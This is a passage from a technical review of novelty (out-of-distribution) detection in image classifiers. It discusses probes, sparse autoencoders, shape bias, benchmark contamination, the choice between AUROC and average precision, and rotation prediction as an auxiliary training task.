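### Information that is present but unused

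A classifier's outputs reveal only the features with enough weight in its final layer to affect them. A linear probe can detect other features in the network. The researcher freezes the network, records one layer's activations for a set of labelled images, and trains a linear classifier to predict the labels from those activations. If the probe predicts the labels of new images well, the layer contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

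Hermann and colleagues trained probes to predict either the shape category or the texture category of cue-conflict pictures. There were 16 categories, so chance was 6.25%. A probe on the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 identified the texture correctly for 80.9% of pictures and the shape for 66.2%, but the network's own classifications matched the shape category only 16.3% of the time. In AlexNet, the probe was more accurate on shape (77.9%) than on texture (65.6%), although the network's own classifications also favoured texture. The networks retained most of the shape information but made little use of it in classification.

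The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they had been trained on cue-conflict pictures and the networks had not. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 also outputs about 100,000 numbers per picture, which gives a probe a lot to learn from. Running the same probe on an untrained network would show how much of its success comes from the probe's own training.

In ResNet-50, the accuracy of the shape probe dropped when the network averaged its activations over all positions in the image. That average is the feature vector f(x), from which the usual novelty scores are computed, so those scores cannot use any shape information lost at this step. In AlexNet, the accuracy of the shape probe declined through the fully connected layers that follow the convolutional ones.

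Ahmed and Courville expected their auxiliary tasks to produce semantic features because of a probe result, which is weak evidence when the pictures are ordinary photographs. If only one of the animals is furry, a probe can identify it from fur texture as easily as the original classifier can. Cue-conflict pictures avoid this problem because their texture gives no useful clue to their shape category, so a probe must use shape features to predict that category.

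Li and colleagues' oracle was also a linear probe, but it was trained to detect novelty. It could score highly by picking up a difference in cameras between the familiar and novel images, so its results don't establish whether the information it used was semantic. Using such an oracle to measure how semantic the features are would bring back the circularity.

### Agreement with human similarity judgements

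Shape and texture labels cover only two properties, and the researcher has to choose them in advance. Human similarity judgements are a broader standard. In a common version of the task, people see three pictures and pick the odd one out. For a network, researchers compute the similarity between the feature vectors of each pair of pictures, usually as the cosine of the angle between them. The picture left out of the most similar pair is the network's odd one out. Researchers then report the share of triplets on which the network and people agree. Random choices would agree a third of the time.

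If asked to pick the odd one out from a tabby cat, a hairless cat and a furry cushion, most people would presumably pick the cushion. If a network's features recorded little besides fur, the tabby and the cushion would be the most similar pair, and the odd one out would be the hairless cat. Triplets like this separate semantic features from low-level ones without anyone having to define the semantic features of a cat.

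Most triplets are less revealing. With two dogs and a fire engine, colour, texture and shape would all lead to the human answer, so a high overall score may not show how a network handles triplets where those features lead to different answers. People also compare pictures both by how alike they look (perceptual similarity) and by what they show (conceptual similarity). Hermann and colleagues cite earlier work in which distances between pictures in the hidden layers of convolutional networks correlated well with human perceptual similarity, although networks of the same kind had a strong texture bias. Burgert and colleagues cite Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues, who argue that agreement with human conceptual structure depends more on how a network is trained than on its size.

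Comparing feature vectors, like probing, does not show which features the final layer uses. It also provides no independent evidence about a network that was trained to agree with the same kind of human judgements. General judgements may also be too coarse for a specialised task, such as separating wolf spiders from tarantulas when the people judging consider all spiders alike.

### Sparse autoencoders

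The individual numbers in a feature vector rarely correspond to one recognisable property. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that represents a layer's activations in units that each ideally correspond to one such property. Its encoder E turns the activations a into a list of unit values, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. Its decoder D then estimates a from the remaining values. Training minimises the squared error, ‖a − D(E(a))‖². Because only k units can be active for any one image, each tends to specialise. The method needs no list of properties in advance, so it could reveal a nuisance feature that nobody had thought to test for.

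Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use this technique in a detector called SAID. They trained one autoencoder on each of four layers of an ImageNet vision transformer, with 2,048 units in each autoencoder. They then stored the average unit values for every known category at each layer. After the classifier predicts a category for a new picture, SAID computes the cosine similarity between the picture's unit values and that category's stored averages at each layer. It averages the four similarities and marks the picture as out of distribution if the result is low.

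Across eight sets of novel pictures, SAID had an average AUROC of 92.4%, compared with 89.4% for the Mahalanobis distance, the best of seven other scores. Most of the gain came from pictures that look unlike ImageNet photographs. SAID beat the Mahalanobis distance by 4.8 to 6.0 points on textures, handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing and medical images, but by only 0.4 to 1.3 points on the other four sets, which are photographs of objects, plants and animals. With a ResNet-50 as the classifier, SAID did worse than the simple maximum logit on SSB-Hard, a set of novel categories that resemble the known ones, scoring 64.3% against 72.5%.

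The results for separate layers suggest the same conclusion. Early layers of the transformer were best at separating known pictures from textures and from ImageNet photographs with added noise or blur. The last layer was best for NINCO, a set of photographs of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 categories. It was also best for ImageNet-R, which shows known categories as drawings, sculptures and similar forms, so the results do not fit a simple split in which early layers respond to appearance and late layers to category. Karmacharya and colleagues count detecting such altered pictures as a success, but under the 2019 hypothesis it is a false alarm because the categories are familiar.

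Their naming of the units is more relevant to measuring features. For each unit, they collected the training pictures that activated it most strongly and asked GPT-5.5, a model that accepts both pictures and text, to describe what the pictures had in common. The sample descriptions in their instructions to the model include both a kind of object ("white and brown dogs") and a low-level property ("vibrant yellow and orange colors"), so one could in principle use the names to sort a network's features into semantic and low-level ones.

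Karmacharya and colleagues took 200 pictures from known categories, 200 from novel ones and 200 with covariate shift, and had GPT-5.5 judge whether the names of the most active units fitted each picture. The names fitted the first group more often than either of the others, and the difference was larger in later layers. Unfamiliar pictures apparently activate features that belong to other things. This agrees with the earlier finding that classifiers often mistake a novel object for a known one because the two share some features.

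However, a name can fit a picture without describing a semantic feature, as "vibrant yellow and orange colors" does for a goldfish. The same model named the units and judged the names, and it was told to reject a name only if it was clearly wrong, so it may have accepted its own mistakes. The names are also based on the pictures that activate a unit most strongly, and the unit may respond to something else in more typical pictures. The autoencoders were also not very sparse, which is another reason to doubt the names. In the later layers, 384 of the 2,048 units, nearly a fifth, were active for every picture.

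More seriously, the autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the activations, whether or not the classifier uses them. To test whether the classifier relies on a unit, a researcher would have to switch the unit off, feed the reconstructed activations back into the network and see whether its answer changes. Karmacharya and colleagues did not report such a test, and they caution that their results for separate layers do not establish causes.

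### Why shape is not the same as semantics

Shape bias is by far the most widely used of these measures, but a high value does not prove that a network has learned semantic features, because an outline is as much a surface property as a texture is. A cat's outline changes when it curls up or turns towards the camera, and a cardboard cut-out of a truck has the same outline as a truck. Geirhos and colleagues define shape more broadly than the silhouette, as all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form. Even under this definition, shape does not determine category, since the shipping container that the shape classifier misclassified in the earlier example had the right form in the relevant respect but belonged to a different category.

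But texture can define a category. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) compared a standard convolutional network with a version designed to favour shape, whose filters read pixels that are further apart and so cover a wider area. Both networks were trained on ImageNet, and the researchers then retrained only the final layer on several small datasets. The shape-oriented network was more accurate on sketches (57.6% against 54.5%) and silhouettes (95.0% against 92.9%), but much less accurate on dog breeds (45.0% against 71.5%). Breeds often have similar outlines and differ in their coats, so a network that relies less on texture loses information that distinguishes them. Widely spaced filters may also miss other fine detail, such as the eyes and muzzle, so coat texture may not explain the entire drop.

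Burgert and colleagues found similar differences between domains when they repeated their suppression tests with a ResNet-50 trained on other kinds of images. Networks trained on medical images were generally affected most by the loss of colour, which matters for diagnosis in skin and tissue samples. Among the three domains they compared, networks for aerial and satellite images depended most on texture, which is useful for identifying things like crop fields that have no characteristic outline.

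The features to measure therefore depend on the task. For a classifier of spider species, the spider's markings are semantic, and the web or leaf behind it is a nuisance feature. A suitable conflict test would place each species against a background typical of another, and a suitable probe would test for the markings. Shape bias could overstate or understate how much the classifier relies on semantic features. If an intervention raised a classifier's shape bias but made it worse at detecting a novel breed of dog, the result would not count against the 2019 hypothesis, because the intervention might have made the classifier rely less on the features that are semantic for that task.

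## Testing whether a detector responds to category or to appearance

A fair test of novelty detection changes the category of the pictures but keeps their appearance the same. The standard test in 2019 changed both, because it used pictures from another dataset as the novel examples. House numbers, for example, belong to none of CIFAR-10's ten categories, but they also differ from its pictures in colour, contrast and composition, and a detector could respond to any of these differences.

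### Detection from pixel values alone

Ahmed and Courville argue that low-level statistics are enough to tell CIFAR-10 from noise, scenes or house numbers. Their appendix describes a detector that contains no classifier. It models the pixel values of CIFAR-10 pictures, one colour channel at a time, as a mixture of three Gaussian distributions. A new picture counts as novel if its pixel values are unlikely under this model. Because the detector considers each pixel value separately, it has no information about shapes or categories. Ahmed and Courville did not test it on house numbers, but the table gives its average precision on five datasets that were common benchmarks at the time.

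| Pictures treated as novel | Average precision |
|---|---|
| TinyImageNet (objects), cropped | 96.8% |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 99.0% |
| LSUN (scenes), cropped | 58.1% |
| LSUN, resized | 99.8% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 99.2% |

The two LSUN results come from the same collection of scenes. The detector picked out whole scenes almost perfectly when they were shrunk to the size of a CIFAR-10 picture, but small patches cut from the scenes were hard to detect. The categories are equally foreign to CIFAR-10 in both cases, so the detector's success depended on how the pictures were prepared.

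Most of the cropped patches are nearly uniform in colour, which explains the failure. Suppose the pixel values in known pictures follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Under this distribution, pixels with the same mean and a standard deviation of σ have an average log-likelihood of −0.92 − σ²/2. Ordinary pictures (σ = 1) score −1.42, while flat patches with σ = 0.5 score −1.04 and so appear more familiar. An equally simple detector that measured only the amount of edge in a picture had an average precision of about 87.5% on the same patches.

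Another problem with using TinyImageNet as a source of novel pictures is that it includes dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which are all CIFAR-10 categories. A detector would therefore score lower for recognising them as familiar.

### Withholding one category at a time

A hold-out-class test withholds one category of a dataset from training and treats its test pictures as novel. Repeating this for each category of a ten-category dataset requires ten classifiers. Ahmed and Courville found the design in a few earlier papers and recommended it as the default test, using CIFAR-10 and the similar ten-category dataset STL-10. On the CIFAR-10 version, their pixel detector had an average precision of 11.2%, against 10% for chance. MSP with an ordinary classifier reached 34.9%, so it must have used something that individual pixel values do not provide.

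The figure depended on which category was withheld, ranging from 14% for automobiles to 49% for deer. A method tested on a single split into known and novel categories could therefore look strong or weak by luck, so Ahmed and Courville withhold every category in turn and average the results.

Noticing an unrecorded species is a very different task from telling a deer from a truck. To represent the practical cases they had in mind, Ahmed and Courville assembled five groups of related ImageNet categories, with about 1,300 training pictures and 50 test pictures per category. They chose from the twenty largest groups in ImageNet's hierarchy and excluded some with unreliable labels. For example, they left out beetles because the pictures of leaf beetles and ladybugs overlapped. The table gives their results for MSP with ordinary training.

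| Group | Categories | Accuracy on known categories | Chance level of AP | AP of MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hounds | 12 | 85.1% | 8.3% | 23.9% |
| Cars | 10 | 77.2% | 10.0% | 21.5% |
| Colubrid snakes | 9 | 69.7% | 11.1% | 18.6% |
| Spiders | 6 | 68.4% | 16.7% | 21.2% |
| Fungi | 6 | 88.2% | 16.7% | 42.6% |

Average precision for the spider *Argiope aurantia* was 13.0%, which is below chance. The classifier tended to be more confident about this withheld spider than about the five it was trained on, perhaps because two of those, the barn spider and the garden spider, look similar to it. With only 50 pictures of each withheld category, single results are imprecise. The black widow's average precision of 29.2% had a standard deviation of 4.4 points over three training runs.

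Taking the training and withheld categories from one dataset removes differences between datasets, but people still photograph each category differently. Ahmed and Courville point out that ringneck snakes are small and usually appear in someone's hand, and race cars usually appear on race tracks. A classifier trained without race cars might flag them as novel because of the track. Averaging results over all the withheld categories makes it less likely that such accidents favour one method, but it cannot show whether a detector responded to the snake or the hand.

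### Average precision or AUROC

Ahmed and Courville report average precision rather than AUROC, because novel objects are rare in practice and finding them matters more than avoiding false alarms. Suppose a detector is tested on 100 novel pictures and 900 known ones, and at some threshold it catches 80 of the novel pictures and raises a false alarm for 10% of the known ones. Its 80 correct alarms and 90 false ones give a precision of 80/170, or 0.47. With 9,000 known pictures and the same threshold, it raises 900 false alarms, and its precision drops to 80/980, or 0.08.

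AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the share of novel pictures caught against the share of known pictures falsely flagged. In both cases the detector catches 80% of novel pictures and falsely flags 10% of known ones, so it sits at the same point on the curve and its AUROC does not change. But a ranger checking the alarms from a camera trap would find something new in nearly half of them in the first case and in one in twelve in the second.

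Average precision has the drawback of depending on the mix of pictures in the test as well as on the detector. MSP's score is nearly three times chance on hounds (23.9%) but only 1.3 times chance on spiders (21.2%), although the two scores are similar. A test in which a tenth of the pictures are novel also does not predict precision in real use. If one picture in 10,000 were novel, the detector in the example would have a precision of 0.0008.

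AUROC is useful for testing the 2019 hypothesis because it measures only how well a score separates novel pictures from known ones. Most later benchmarks use it. Average precision is better for judging whether a detector is usable in practice, provided that the test contains a realistic proportion of novel objects.

### Grading novel categories by difficulty

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) introduced the Semantic Shift Benchmark in *Open-Set Recognition*, a paper mainly about the correlation between a classifier's accuracy and its detection of novel categories. They object that older tests define "novel category" vaguely. In one such test, a classifier might learn to name airplanes, automobiles, ships and trucks, and then have to flag bicycles, bees, porcupines and babies. Four categories give it little chance to learn what makes a category, so it may respond to appearance instead. By contrast,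 a dataset of birds varies in one respect, the species, and a classifier trained on 100 species has a reasonable chance of learning how species differ.

The benchmark has three parts with closely related categories (birds, cars and aircraft) and a fourth based on ImageNet. For the birds, Vaze and colleagues used existing labels for 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. They calculated how often each attribute occurs in pictures of each species, giving a row of 312 frequencies per species. They compared the rows to measure how similar each novel species is to the known ones. The least similar species are labelled "Easy", the most similar "Hard", and those in between "Medium".

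For ImageNet, Vaze and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree from general to specific. The known categories are the usual 1,000, and the candidate novel categories come from ImageNet-21K, the much larger collection that includes those 1,000. For each candidate, they added up the steps in the tree to every known category, and they sorted the candidates by this total. They then selected 1,000 categories for the Easy split and 1,000 for the Hard one, with 50,000 pictures in each.

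With the maximum logit as the score, AUROC was 78.7% on the Easy ImageNet split and 72.8% on the Hard one. For birds, it was 88.3% on the Easy species and 79.3% on the rest. Increasing the number of randomly chosen novel ImageNet categories from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points. The difficulty of a test evidently depends much more on which categories are novel than on how many.

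Adding up a novel category's distances to all the known categories is a questionable way to find hard categories. A novel category that is 2 steps from one known category and 20 steps from the other 999 has a total of 19,982. One that is 18 steps from all 1,000 has a lower total, 18,000, and so counts as harder, but the first is probably easier to mistake for a known category because it is so close to one of them.

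Classifiers for birds or cars usually start from a network trained on ImageNet, which contains some of the same birds and cars. Vaze and colleagues instead started from a network trained without labels on photographs of places, so that its earlier training would not include the novel categories.

### Known objects in the novel pictures

A picture from a category far from the known ones in WordNet can still contain a known object. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random pictures from each of the common test sets for ImageNet classifiers and counted those that showed an object from the 1,000 known categories. The share was 41.6% in the Hard split of the Semantic Shift Benchmark and 53.4% in the Easy split. Known objects appeared in 59.5% of the pictures from a widely used selection of Places365 scenes, 25.6% of those from a dataset of textures, and 4.9% of those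 from OpenImage-O, whose photographs human labellers had checked.

Some of these errors affect whole categories. For instance, the scene set includes hayfields as a novel category, although hay is an ImageNet category. Others come from objects that happen to appear in an image, such as an airplane in a picture labelled "sky" or a plate beside a table knife.

Both kinds of error penalise the better classifier. One picture shows a flying fox, a novel category, hanging in front of oranges, a known one. A vision transformer recognised the oranges confidently enough that the detector accepted the picture as known, and the benchmark scored this as a mistake. A weaker ResNet-50 classified the animal as a squirrel monkey, but with so little confidence that the detector flagged the picture as novel, and the benchmark scored this as a success.

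A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let q be the share of supposedly novel pictures that show known objects. An ideal detector would rank all the truly novel pictures correctly and could not distinguish the others from ordinary known pictures, so its AUROC would be

(1 − q) × 1 + q × ½ = 1 − q/2

This gives 79% for the Hard split and 73% for the Easy one. The maximum logit scored 78.7% on the Easy split, above the ideal 73%, which suggests that it gained points by failing to recognise known objects. Many of these objects are small or in the background, and it is debatable whether a detector should treat such pictures as known. Either way, differences of a point or two on these splits mean little.

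Cleaning the sets also revealed a larger advantage for the Mahalanobis distance over MSP. Bitterwolf and colleagues measured the share of novel pictures a detector misses at a threshold that accepts 95% of known ones. After they removed the contaminated pictures from Species, a set of photographs of plants, animals and fungi, this miss rate fell by 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis distance and by 25.6 points for MSP.

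NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects) is a clean set of 5,879 pictures in 64 categories. Its creators inspected every picture themselves, with the five ImageNet categories that a vision transformer rated most likely shown beside it as a reminder. They discarded unclear cases and any category that fits even one of the keywords for a known category. For example, they excluded Sumatran orangutans because one keyword for the known category is simply "orangutan", although another names only the Bornean species. They kept northern elephant seals because the similar known category is sea lions, which elephant seals are not.

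Results for single categories show failures that an average hides. The best detector Bitterwolf and colleagues tested, a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis distance, missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, usually classifying them as sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which it classified as bagels. A similar network that had fur seals among its categories labelled 92% of the seal pictures correctly, so the seals can be recognised.

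Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested detectors on artificial pictures that any detector should reject, including plain black ones, which a broken camera might produce. With ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, the Mahalanobis distance accepted every black picture as known, while MSP rejected them all. A detector that does well on natural photographs of novel categories can therefore still miss an obvious fault in the picture.

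### Keeping the appearance constant

NINCO solves the contamination problem, but its novel pictures can still differ in appearance from the known ones. More than half of its categories come from Species, a set of iNaturalist pictures, and others come from datasets of food or of objects in nursing homes. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) argue that a detector could exploit such differences in source, so they took all their novel pictures from ImageNet-21K, which was collected in the same way as the known pictures.

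Yang and colleagues spent most of their effort removing doubtful categories. They discarded all broader and narrower terms for the known categories, because a picture labelled "frozen dessert" may well show ice cream, which is a known category. They also discarded organisms, because WordNet mixes biological groups with everyday ones and does not record, for instance, that cattle are herbivores. Filtering by its hierarchy would therefore leave pictures of known animals in the test.

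That left 5,074 candidates, and comparing each with 1,000 known categories would have taken over five million comparisons. Yang and colleagues compared only categories with the same parent in WordNet, such as ovens and microwaves, which reduced the number to 13,831 pairs. They rejected candidates that people could not tell from a known category in photographs. A viola looks like a violin unless the two are side by side, and nearly every picture of an aqualung shows a scuba diver, which is a known category. Finally, they checked the 1,000 pictures that most resembled ImageNet's own.

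Yang and colleagues also removed categories whose novelty depends on what the classifier has learned. A network trained only on dogs and vehicles may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles. A cat could then count as either a novel category or a familiar one, "animal", with an unusual appearance. They used the WordNet tree to find the broadest distinctions that would separate ImageNet's categories, then excluded candidates that fell under the resulting groups.

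The finished dataset, ImageNet-OOD, contains 31,807 pictures in 637 categories. Most are artefacts and food, such as staplers and fried eggs, though nurses, astronauts and a few other people remain despite the rule about organisms. The rules that keep the set clean also leave it with no unfamiliar animal species, the main practical case in the 2019 paper, and few of the new categories that closely resemble familiar ones, which are the hardest to detect. A detector could therefore do well on ImageNet-OOD and still fail on spiders. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* used both ImageNet-OOD and NINCO in 2025, which makes sense because each has a weakness the other lacks.

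### How much of detection is a response to appearance

Yang and colleagues tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The table gives the average AUROC for seven of the scores. Maximum cosine uses the angle between a picture's features and a category's weights. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how unusual the features are, and ASH-B simplifies the features before computing the logits. The known pictures in the last column are drawings, sculptures and other renditions of known categories from ImageNet-R, instead of photographs from ImageNet.

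| Score | OpenImage-O against ImageNet | ImageNet-OOD against ImageNet | ImageNet-OOD against renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 38.9% |
| Maximum cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% | 36.3% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 76.0% | 64.8% | 37.8% |

ASH-B beat MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but did slightly worse than MSP on ImageNet-OOD, where the best-performing score, maximum cosine, beat MSP by only 0.9 points. Yang and colleagues examined the pictures on which the scores disagreed most and found that ViM tended to flag those resembling textures, while ASH-B tended to flag those resembling text. OpenImage-O seems to contain more of both kinds than ImageNet-OOD. The two sets also contain different categories, so appearance may not account for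 the whole difference in results.

Every figure in the last column is below 50%, which means that the detectors more often than not ranked a familiar object in a drawing or sculpture as more novel than a new kind of object in a photograph. MSP made this mistake least often. When Yang and colleagues set each detector's threshold to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD, MSP also rejected 18.0% of the correctly classified ImageNet photographs and 41.9% of the correctly classified renditions. The energy score rejected 19.3% and 61.2%. Some other benchmarks also count such altered pictures as known, an approach called full-spectrum detection.

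Renditions might be easier to flag simply because they are less like ImageNet photographs than ImageNet-OOD is. To allow for this, Yang and colleagues measured how far each picture was from the nearest ImageNet picture, using the features of a separate network trained without labels on other photographs. They split both sets into 100 groups by distance and fitted a line to AUROC against distance. For energy, the line for the renditions started between 85.0% and 87.4%, and the line for ImageNet-OOD between 75.5% and 77.9%. The gap was similar for ViM and for ReAct, which limits unusually large activations, but for MSP the two ranges overlapped. Energy, ViM and ReAct therefore detected a change in appearance more readily than a change in category, even at the same distance.

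Zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich made it look less familiar to four detectors, although the classifier still labelled it correctly. A ResNet-50 labelled the original photograph with almost 100% confidence, and MSP, energy, ViM and ReAct all ranked it as more familiar than 99% of ImageNet-OOD. After Yang and colleagues zoomed in on the bird, the network's confidence was still 98%, and MSP ranked the image as more familiar than 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD. The share fell further for energy (83.7%), ViM (61.6%) and ReAct (61.4%). They chose this picture as an illustration, so it does not show how often zooming has such an effect.

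Testing untrained networks is a more systematic check. A network with random weights has learned no categories, so nothing is novel to it and a detector built on it should have an AUROC of about 50%. Yang and colleagues tried seven scores on five ResNet-50s with random weights. The scores tended to mark blurred ImageNet photographs as novel, and noisy photographs and the renditions as known. On ImageNet-OOD, their AUROCs stayed near 50%.

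The last result supports the dataset, because it shows that random features barely distinguish ImageNet-OOD from ImageNet. It serves the same purpose as Ahmed and Courville's pixel detector, which could barely detect a withheld category. The other results show that these scores can respond to blur or noise even when the network is untrained. They do not explain how trained networks behave, though, since untrained networks scored renditions as familiar and trained networks scored them as novel.

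The conclusion that newer scores hardly improve on MSP also depends on the network. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that several feature-based scores, including the Mahalanobis distance, clearly beat MSP on NINCO when they used a vision transformer first trained on ImageNet-21K. The Mahalanobis distance often did worse with other networks. Of the scores they tested, only a variant of the Mahalanobis distance and a score based on cosines beat MSP fairly consistently. Yang and colleagues tested only convolutional networks trained on the 1,000 known categories, so the transformer's richer features may explain the difference. NINCO's mixed sources may also have helped. The two papers used different networks and different pictures, so comparing their results cannot separate these explanations.

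### Novel categories or wrong answers

Researchers also disagree about what a detector should flag. In new-class detection, it should flag every picture of a novel category and no picture of a known one. In failure detection, it should flag every picture that the classifier gets wrong. Both definitions require it to flag novel objects, because the classifier always gets them wrong. The definitions differ when the classifier mistakes one known category for another, such as a beagle for a basset hound. Flagging that picture is correct in failure detection but an error in new-class detection.

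MSP performed best at failure detection, with an AUROC of 86.9% for ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD, compared with 84.1% for the maximum logit and 83.1% for energy. Both had been slightly better than MSP at detecting new classes. Yang and colleagues explain the reversal by separating the known images that the classifier labels correctly from those it labels wrongly.

| AUROC for separating | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy |
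|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled known pictures from novel ones | 86.9% | 86.3% | 85.4% |
| Wrongly labelled known pictures from novel ones | 54.7% | 61.8% | 62.4% |
| Correctly labelled known pictures from wrongly labelled ones | 86.4% | 77.7% | 76.2% |

If the classifier's accuracy is a, the AUROC for new-class detection is a times the first row plus (1 − a) times the second. At 78% accuracy, switching from MSP to the maximum logit lowers this total by about 0.5 points through the correctly labelled pictures and raises it by about 1.6 through the wrongly labelled ones. The small net gain comes entirely from scoring more of the wrongly labelled pictures as familiar, and the maximum logit is no better at separating novel objects from correctly labelled pictures.

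Suppose the beagle's logits for three categories are 10, 10 and 0. MSP flags the picture because the highest probability is only 0.5, but the maximum logit accepts it because 10 is a high value. Yang and colleagues point out that this is the opposite of what catching failures requires. For the 2019 hypothesis, however, accepting the picture is correct, because a beagle belongs to a known category even when the classifier misidentifies it. A paper that reports only failure detection therefore cannot show whether more semantic features help with novel categories, because its results could improve through better recognition of the classifier's mistakes.

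### Known pictures with several valid labels

Even when the set of novel pictures is clean, confidence-based scores also tend to flag ImageNet photographs that show several known objects, such as a keyboard and a mouse. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* identifies these photographs using later human annotations that list every valid label. The AUROC for separating them from ImageNet-OOD was about 60%, with networks ranging from a ResNet-18 to a very large transformer trained on internet pictures.

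Nothing about these pictures is novel, so a detector that flags one makes a mistake in new-class detection. Flagging it may still count as correct in failure detection, because ImageNet's original labels name only one object per picture, and a network that answers "mouse" for a picture labelled "keyboard" is scored as wrong.

Li and colleagues also give an example of the reverse problem, in which novel pictures don't make the classifier uncertain. All the confidence-based scores performed at about chance on the "striped" category of the textures dataset. But Bitterwolf and colleagues mention that pictures in this category often show zebras, which are an ImageNet class, so at least some of the apparent overconfidence about novel textures may be correct recognition of zebras.

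### A checklist for published results

A reader who meets a claim that some method detects novel categories better can check the following points.

1. Find out which categories are novel and how closely they resemble the known ones. An improvement on trucks and frogs says little about spiders.
2. Compare the sources of the known and novel pictures, and how the researchers cropped, resized and compressed them. Any difference is a possible cue.
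3. Look for a pixel-only detector or an untrained network as a control. If either does clearly better than chance, the test does not isolate category.
4. Check whether anyone inspected the novel pictures for known objects. If a share q contains them, an ideal detector's AUROC is only about 1 − q/2.
5. Ask what the network saw before its final training. Categories that appeared in an earlier dataset are not new to it, even if they are missing from the final list of labels.
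6. Check how the researchers chose the settings of the score. ODIN, a variant of MSP that slightly alters each picture and rescales the logits, has two settings that earlier work tuned separately for each set of novel pictures. Ahmed and Courville fixed them in advance, because a real user has no novel pictures to tune on.
7. Read average precision against its chance level, and AUROC together with the expected share of novel objects in use. Results for each category and the variation between training runs show whether a few easy categories or a lucky run produced the gain.
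8. Establish whether a correct alarm means a novel category or any wrong answer, and how the test treats known pictures with several valid labels.
9. Look for the rate of false alarms on known objects with a changed appearance, such as drawings, blurred photographs or a closer view. A method that gains on novel categories but flags many more of these may only have become more sensitive to appearance.

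## Adding self-supervised tasks during training

If a network is trained only to tell cars from trucks, learning about wheels doesn't help it, because both have them. Ahmed and Courville proposed adding a second task for which such properties are useful. Their auxiliary tasks are self-supervised, meaning that a program generates the correct answers from the pictures, so these tasks need no human labelling.

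### Two tasks on one set of features

Their main auxiliary task, rotation prediction, requires only one new part: a second linear layer with an output for each possible rotation (0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees). It uses the same features f(x) as the layer that names the categories. The loss has two terms:

combined loss = classification loss + λ × auxiliary loss

Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct answer. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for an upright cat, and "90 degrees" a probability of 0.7 for a rotated one, the two losses are 0.105 and 0.357. With λ = 0.5, the total is 0.284.

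In practice, training alternates between the two terms, which keeps the tasks learning at similar rates:

1. The network receives labelled pictures in their normal orientation. The classification loss adjusts the category layer and the shared layers that compute the features.
2. The network receives rotated pictures. The rotation loss adjusts the rotation layer and the same shared layers.

The rotation layer is not needed after training, because scores such as MSP use only the category layer. Ahmed and Courville chose λ by classification accuracy on held-out training pictures, so no novel pictures influenced the choice. They used λ = 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 1.0 for STL-10.

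If the classification data included rotated pictures, the category layer would have to output "cat" for a cat in all four orientations, which favours features that stay the same when the picture turns. Predicting the rotation requires features that change, so a network trained to do both would have to keep two separate groups of features. Ahmed and Courville wanted the tasks to share features, and therefore trained the category layer only on unrotated pictures.

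### What it takes to recognise which way is up

*Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the case for rotation prediction with a zebra. A network may be able to identify the zebra from its stripes alone, but the stripes do not show whether it is upside down. To predict rotation, the network has to learn something about the animal's shape, such as that the legs are below the body. In the example of cars and trucks, wheels would similarly become useful because they are on the underside of the vehicle.

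But the category layer would still give wheels no weight, so they would not affect MSP. The auxiliary task can improve MSP only by changing features that the category layer uses, perhaps by making the description of a truck's shape more complete.

A network may also be able to predict rotation without any knowledge of objects. In many outdoor photographs the sky is brighter than the ground, so a network could find the top of the picture from brightness alone. *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2020) tested an extreme version of this problem by adding marks that revealed the orientation of CIFAR-10 pictures. A network trained to predict rotation from these pictures learned features that were of little use for later tasks. When a second network was trained to alter the pictures so that rotation was harder to predict, it learned to erase the marks, and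 the first network's features improved dramatically. The experiment shows that a network can learn to predict rotation without learning about objects, though ordinary photographs may rarely contain such reliable cues.

Some objects also have no usual way up. A spider photographed from above can face in any direction, so predicting its orientation may teach a network little about spiders.

### Rotation prediction in the hold-out-class tests

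For each withheld category, Ahmed and Courville trained three classifiers with the auxiliary task and three without it. The table gives their averages, with MSP as the novelty score.

| Known and novel categories | AP, classification only | AP, with rotation | Accuracy, classification only | Accuracy, with rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 34.92% | 40.22% | 96.03% | 96.83% |
| STL-10 | 21.07% | 24.41% | 85.77% | 89.92% |
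| Hounds | 23.92% | 24.66% | 85.09% | 85.25% |
| Cars | 21.54% | 21.66% | 77.17% | 76.72% |
| Colubrid snakes | 18.62% | 20.23% | 69.74% | 70.51% |
| Spiders | 21.20% | 22.90% | 68.40% | 68.68% |
| Fungi | 42.56% | 44.19% | 88.23% | 88.47% |

On CIFAR-10, average precision rose for all ten withheld categories, but unevenly. It rose from 38.06% to 53.12% for cats and from 40.91% to 52.39% for frogs, but only from 28.35% to 29.36% for ships. Cats and frogs accounted for half of the total gain, and the other eight categories gained 3.3 points on average. On STL-10, the gains ranged from 1.4 points for cars to 7.1 for birds. Results with ODIN, the variant of MSP, were similar on average (36.63% to 41.56% on CIFAR-10), although ODIN got worse at detecting ships.

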